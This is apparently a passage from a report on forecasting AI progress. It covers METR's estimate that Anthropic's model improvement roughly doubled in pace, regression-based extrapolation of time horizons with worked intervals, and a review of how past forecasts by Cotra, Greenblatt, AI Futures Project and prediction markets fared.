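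METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining these causes, drawing on internal benchmark scores, compute figures and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the resulting assessment in detail. METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

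The main public evidence of a speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the scores just before October 2025 were too low, that error would account for part of the measured speed-up.

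Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of whether progress has sped up. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. The ratio is about 1.4 if the second period ends with Fable 5.1, which had 164 points in mid-September, and 1.9 if it ends with Fable 5.2, which had 174. The scores support an acceleration, but its size depends heavily on which model is used as the endpoint.

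It also matters whether the pace of progress has changed or the models made one large jump. A jump worth a year's progress, added to a normal year, doubles the gain over twelve months, but the following year would be normal again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the results from public models alone. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which he thinks rules out that explanation. One year of data from one company is still a short record for choosing between the two.

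METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

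If AI did cause most of the change, it must have sped up algorithmic research by more than the headline figure, because algorithms are only one input to progress, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute contributes progress at a rate g_c and algorithms at a rate g_a, doubling the total while compute grows as before requires algorithms to contribute 2g_a + g_c, which is 2 + g_c/g_a times their old rate. This multiplier is three if the two contribute equally, 2.8 under Ho and colleagues' central estimates, and six if compute contributes 80% and algorithms 20%. Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, uses two to three.

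Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the faster progress came from gains that were easier to make, such as those from reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If such gains run out, progress could slow again even with more AI assistance. To tell how much these gains contributed, an outsider would need to know how the efficiency of each stage of training had changed.

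That kind of information is among the material Anthropic redacted, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can compare the AECI result with public benchmarks, but they can't check the 80% attribution or judge whether METR chose the best interpretation of what it saw.

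An earlier Anthropic document shows how much private details can matter. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

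## Extrapolation methods and how past forecasts fared

Most forecasts from a capability curve fit a line to the results of a handful of leading models and extend it. Ordinary regression formulas give the margin of error, which is wide even when the points lie close to the line.

### One extrapolation in full

Suppose a forecaster fits a trend line to six models released at even intervals over 18 months. Their time horizons double every four months on average, and individual models typically land half a doubling above or below the line. The line reaches four hours at the last model's release date.

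The forecaster takes base-2 logarithms of the horizons, so that one unit is one doubling, and fits

y = a + bt

Here t is the release date in months and b is 0.25 doublings a month, so the doubling time, 1/b, is four months. The uncertainty of the slope depends on the scatter around the line, s = 0.5, and on how widely the release dates spread around their mean:

S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = 2 × (9² + 5.4² + 1.8²) = 226.8

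standard error of b = s/√S = 0.033

With six points and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. That puts the slope between 0.158 and 0.342, which means a doubling time of 2.9 to 6.3 months.

A prediction for a new model released at date t₀ has a larger standard error:

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/S)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Twelve months after the last model, t₀ is 21 months from the mean date, and the standard error is 0.88 doublings. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a margin of 2.45 doublings, or a factor of about 5.5 in either direction.

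| Months after the last model | Central forecast | 95% prediction interval | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 hours | 1.8 to 24 hours | 3.6 |
| 6 | 11 hours | 2.8 to 46 hours | 4.1 |
| 12 | 32 hours | 6 to 175 hours | 5.5 |
| 24 | 256 hours | 24 to 2,700 hours | 10.5 |

Twelve models in the same 18 months would narrow the interval for the doubling time to between 3.3 and 5.2 months. Six models spread over three years would narrow it slightly more, to between 3.4 and 4.9 months, but only if growth had kept the same pace throughout.

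These formulas assume that each model's error is unrelated to the others', but METR notes in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that errors in time horizons are highly correlated. An error that shifts every horizon equally doesn't change the slope, but one that grows with task length does. If a suite turns each true doubling into 1.2 measured ones, a true doubling time of 4.8 months will be measured as 4 months. The points will fit the line just as well as before, and the interval won't include this error.

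Forecasters also tend to plot only the models that set a record. This favours lucky measurements and removes most of the points below the line, so the scatter looks too small. It can also change the slope if testers evaluate more models over time. With random errors of half a doubling, the top score among two equally capable models will be 0.28 doublings too high on average, and the top score among ten will be 0.77 too high. Going from two candidates to ten over the 18 months would add about half a doubling to the true 4.5 and shorten the measured doubling time from 4 months to 3.6.

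### Which trend to extend

The period used to estimate a doubling time often matters more than the margin of error on that estimate. A forecaster in early 2026 could start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025 and choose among several of METR's doubling times. The table also includes a mixture that averages the long-run and post-2024 growth rates, and an accelerating curve in which the first doubling takes 131 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

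| Rule | After 10 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (197 days) | 16 hours | 70 hours |
| Trend since 2023 (131 days) | 27 hours | 250 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (89 days) | 57 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Mixture | 30 hours | 330 hours |
| Accelerating | 30 hours | 1,100 hours |

GPT-6 Astra, which was available by mid-September 2026, had a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, according to the report that Faisal cites. The long-run trend was far too slow to predict this. The other four rules missed by 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, which is about the scatter of a single model, so we can't use this result to choose among them, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of six after two years.

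Extrapolating the long-run trend makes sense if the recent speed-up was a one-off, because that trend averages over several changes in how developers build models. Extrapolating the recent trend assumes that whatever caused the speed-up will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026 on METR's new task suite, calculates a recent doubling time of 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year. It predicts a return to the long-run doubling time of seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' computing power that they can't keep scaling it up as fast. In November 2026 the doubling time on checkable tasks was still 3.6 months, but the predicted period runs to the end of 2027.

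Using a mixture of the two trends is safer than relying on either one if the forecaster keeps the two possibilities separate. A forecaster who gives each trend a 50% chance should expect either about 70 hours or about 1,600 hours after two years, rather than the 330 hours in the table, which is a compromise that matches neither trend.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The best-known argument for an accelerating curve appears in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecasting group also produced *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group reasons that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. If so, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which an exponential curve never does.

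In the simplest version, the first doubling takes D months and each later doubling takes a fraction r as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings then take D/(1 − r) months. If D is four months and r is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

One reader objected that any AI system is finite, so its horizon would stay finite even if it grew from 10 years to 1,000 or 10,000. AI Futures Project agreed that exponentials are much more common in general, but still thinks an accelerating curve is right for this trend. METR's formula helps show where they disagree, because it gives an infinite horizon only if a model's success rate stops falling as tasks get longer. As long as β is above zero, the success rate keeps falling and the horizon is finite.

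In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a reason why that might happen. Few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. Most large software projects may be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that reliably handles 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

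In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects acceleration to matter mostly after models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Before that point, Greenblatt gives a 10% to 15% chance that it will make doublings twice as fast as expected. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project gives about 35%.

Past data can hardly settle this, since several growth curves fit METR's results about equally well. In the worked example, an accelerating curve with r = 0.9 that rises by the same 4.5 doublings over the 18 months as the straight line never departs from that line by more than 0.27 doublings, about half the scatter of a single model. But it predicts 30-fold growth in the following year instead of eightfold, and an infinite horizon about 30 months after the last model. Even a clear bend in the data would be ambiguous, because the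 flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would bend the curve upwards with no change in the pace of progress.

In AI Futures Project's model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder (an AI system able to do all of a leading company's coding) from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter at all. Other settings also matter, and two people who tried plain exponential growth in the same model got 2035 and 2042.

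Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and forecasts 99% automation of AI research in 2032. It leaves out time horizons, which removes the most sensitive assumption, but Kwa describes the remaining inputs as "basically educated guesses". Testing the model against earlier data probably isn't feasible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Forecasts also depend on the target horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, plain exponential growth would take over five and a half years to reach the old target at the old rate, and 3.6 years to reach the new target at the new rate. A quarter of that reduction comes from the change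 of target, which Kokotajlo made because Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive.

### Forecasts for 2025

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it makes numerical predictions with dates. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's later audit implies that the highest honest score is 84%, slightly below the prediction. Flaws in the benchmark may therefore explain part of the miss, but they can't explain most of it, because the actual score was well below 84%.

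The scenario's time horizons are harder to score because the group had published an erroneous graph, which showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. By the group's grading, actual progress was 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph but 1.04 times the pace of a corrected path from the same model.

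The corrected path appeared almost exactly right in early 2026, but this was weak evidence about the rest of the year because the path accelerates. It reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. In November, the best models' 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and their 80% horizon must be shorter. The path therefore looks at least three times too high.

AI Futures Project estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its quantitative predictions for 2025. The estimate depends on the weighting, since averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power. A regrading later in 2026 gave 70% to 90%, partly because it dropped old predictions, including the missed ones about benchmark scores from mid-2025.

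A survey of 421 people provides a broader test. They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, and Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
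| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting figures exclude OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open and raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecasts did well, though people who answered after the announcement had an easier job. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified partly because they expected a rapid climb to near saturation. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend or thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

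The same respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Some of this error came from an outdated starting figure. People who forecast benchmark scores well don't necessarily forecast AI's economic effects well.

### Forecasts for 2026

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, gave forecasters a simple rule that horizons double every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when it came out that February, so the rule predicted 6.6 hours for the best model in September 2026. The faster four-month trend, which the paper also discussed, predicted 27 hours. The actual horizon was about 40 hours, six times the first prediction and 1.5 times the second.

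In November 2025, METR estimated an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might do within six months. It bootstrapped its data, calculated a growth rate for OpenAI's models in each resample, and projected that rate forward from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It started the projection before the model's release date, because developers may have similar models in-house earlier. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

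Two months before that date, Claude Opus 4.6 had a published horizon of 14.5 hours, which METR later corrected to about 12. METR's limit applied only to OpenAI, so this doesn't refute it. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours as of February 20, no better than GPT-5.2. But anyone who had applied the limit to the whole industry would have seen another company reach a supposedly extreme outcome early.

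Greenblatt's forecast shows the danger of reading too much into a quiet period. In August 2025, after GPT-5 was only a modest improvement, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double every 170 days for about two years. The doubling time that year had been 135 days, but Greenblatt thought this might reflect a single jump with o3. Doubling every 170 days from the GPT-5 horizon METR reported at the time would have given 12 hours by September 2026, or 18 hours starting from the revised figure on the new suite. Both are less than half the actual horizon.

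METR's staff also expected slower progress. In an informal poll in late 2025, ten to twelve of them gave an average probability of 68% that the longest horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both probabilities are conditional on METR still being able to report a comparable number.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that AI agents would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate in case the faster recent trend continued. After Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

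| Forecast of the longest 50% horizon | For | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | September 2026 | 12 to 18 hours |
| METR staff, late 2025 | End of 2026 | 68% above 16 hours, 29% above 32 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours (60% range 15 to about 40) |
| Cotra, after Opus 4.6 | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours |
| Reported in November 2026 | | About 40 hours |

Cotra's first forecast was too low and the second looks too high, although METR may not yet have measured the year's best model. The January range was about as wide as was statistically justified. Its ends were a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 from the median, close to the factor of 1.8 in the worked example for a 60% interval one year ahead. The revision put much more weight on one model, even though the interval for that model's horizon was very wide.

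Prediction markets and professional forecasters made similar errors. When GPT-5 was still the reference point, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) gave only a 15% chance of 16 hours or more. In about February 2026, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of more than 20 hours and a 14% chance of more than 40. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, had expected the 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) relays a report that Claude Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes in late May.

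### Estimates from other benchmarks

METR takes weeks to test a model, so some forecasters estimate its horizon from scores that are already public. They fit a line relating earlier models' general capability scores to their METR horizons, then use it to estimate the new model's horizon.

In February 2026, one forecaster estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from a fit to ten benchmarks and eight earlier models. The fit gave Opus 4.6 a much longer horizon than GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because of one score on an abstract reasoning test. The forecaster distrusted this result, since developers choose which scores to publish, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR then reported 14.5 and 6.5 hours. The first fit had ranked the two models correctly, but after the forecaster added scores from another new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new fit wrongly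 put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos, a third longer than that of Opus 4.6. Its fit to 14 reasoning models explained 97.7% of the variation in their horizons. A conversion from SWE-bench Verified scores alone implied a 5.7-fold increase over Opus 4.6, to about 68 hours. Both predictions are at or above the limit of what METR's task suite can measure, so METR's 50% figures don't show which was closer. At an 80% success rate, Mythos's horizon was about 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6, roughly midway between the two predicted increases on a logarithmic scale. A close fit to past models is thus weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate for a model better than all of them.

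### Errors in both directions

Past forecasts have been both too high and too low, so the record doesn't support a simple correction such as assuming that forecasters are always too cautious. Cotra's forecasts are the clearest example. In the survey for 2025, Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark, yet came third out of 421. For 2026, Cotra forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a time horizon of 24 hours. The index had reached 174 by November, and the time horizon was also longer than expected.

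Two patterns fit most of the cases, though there is little evidence for either. Forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to its ceiling, and undershot on measures with no ceiling, such as revenue and the 2026 time horizon. They also revised their forecasts too much after the latest release. GPT-5 led Greenblatt to expect slower growth than actually followed, while Opus 4.6 led Cotra to expect faster growth than METR has found so far.

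There are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. All the horizon forecasts for 2026 concern one number from one organisation, and the forecasters worked from the same chart and often read one another's work. If six forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey all depend on progress by the same few companies in the same year. A review from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether stated probabilities are reliable.

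### A procedure for extrapolating

A forecaster can't remove these uncertainties but can include them in the forecast. The steps below use the worked example of six models, with a doubling time of four months.

1. Define the outcome. The forecast should name the task suite, the success rate, the date and what happens if the suite changes. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will use an updated suite if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty. Revisions need a rule as well. A forecast that the horizon would pass 14 hours came true with Opus 4.6's first figure and became false again after METR's correction.

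2. Hold elicitation fixed, or estimate its effect. If reruns of an old and a new model show that the elicitation gap shrank by half a doubling over the 18 months, the forecaster should subtract that from the measured rise of 4.5 doublings. The doubling time becomes 4.5 months instead of four.

3. Drop each model in turn and refit. Models at either end of the period have the most influence on the slope. If the newest model is one doubling too high, the doubling time falls from 4 months to about 3.5. The same error in one of the two middle models changes it by only about 0.1 months. Passing this check isn't enough, since AISI's cyber trend passed it shortly before two new models broke the trend.

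4. Refit with other curves and another success rate. The forecast should cover the range of results from all plausible curves, not only the one that fits best. In early 2026, some readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly since o3 than the 50% horizon, and suspected that noise had inflated the latter. Mythos then brought the 80% horizon to about nine times o3's in a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. The levels also depend on the method. METR (2026) suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, and finds anything from no change to 50% hard to rule out.

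5. Widen the interval for untested tasks. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human times widens the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, but the choice of tasks matters more. METR's change of suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although about two-thirds of the new suite's tasks came from the old one. As METR points out, its intervals describe what an entirely new set of tasks might give, so a result inside them is less reassuring when so many tasks are the same. If another reasonable suite would typically change the slope by a fifth, the one-year prediction in the example spans a factor of about eight each way instead of 5.5. Work that a program can't check needs its own data, because no widening of this interval will cover it.

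6. Allow for a break in the trend. METR's chart shows one likely break in about six years, around 2024. If breaks happen at random, one in six years suggests a 15% chance in any given year, but a single event is also compatible with anything from 0.4% to 60%. The forecaster therefore has to choose a probability largely by judgement, and should say so. A break that doubled the growth rate would turn eightfold growth over the year into 64-fold growth, and one that halved it would leave less than threefold growth.

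7. State in advance what result would change the forecast. Suppose the choice is between a doubling time of four months and one of seven, with the same starting point and a scatter of half a doubling. After three months, the predictions are only 0.3 doublings apart. A new model exactly on the faster trend would then favour it by odds of just 1.2 to 1. After six months the odds would be 2.3 to 1, and after a year 27 to 1. A single release soon after the forecast should therefore change it very little unless the result is far outside the interval. For decisions that can't wait a year, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several scenarios and tying a reassessment to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own.
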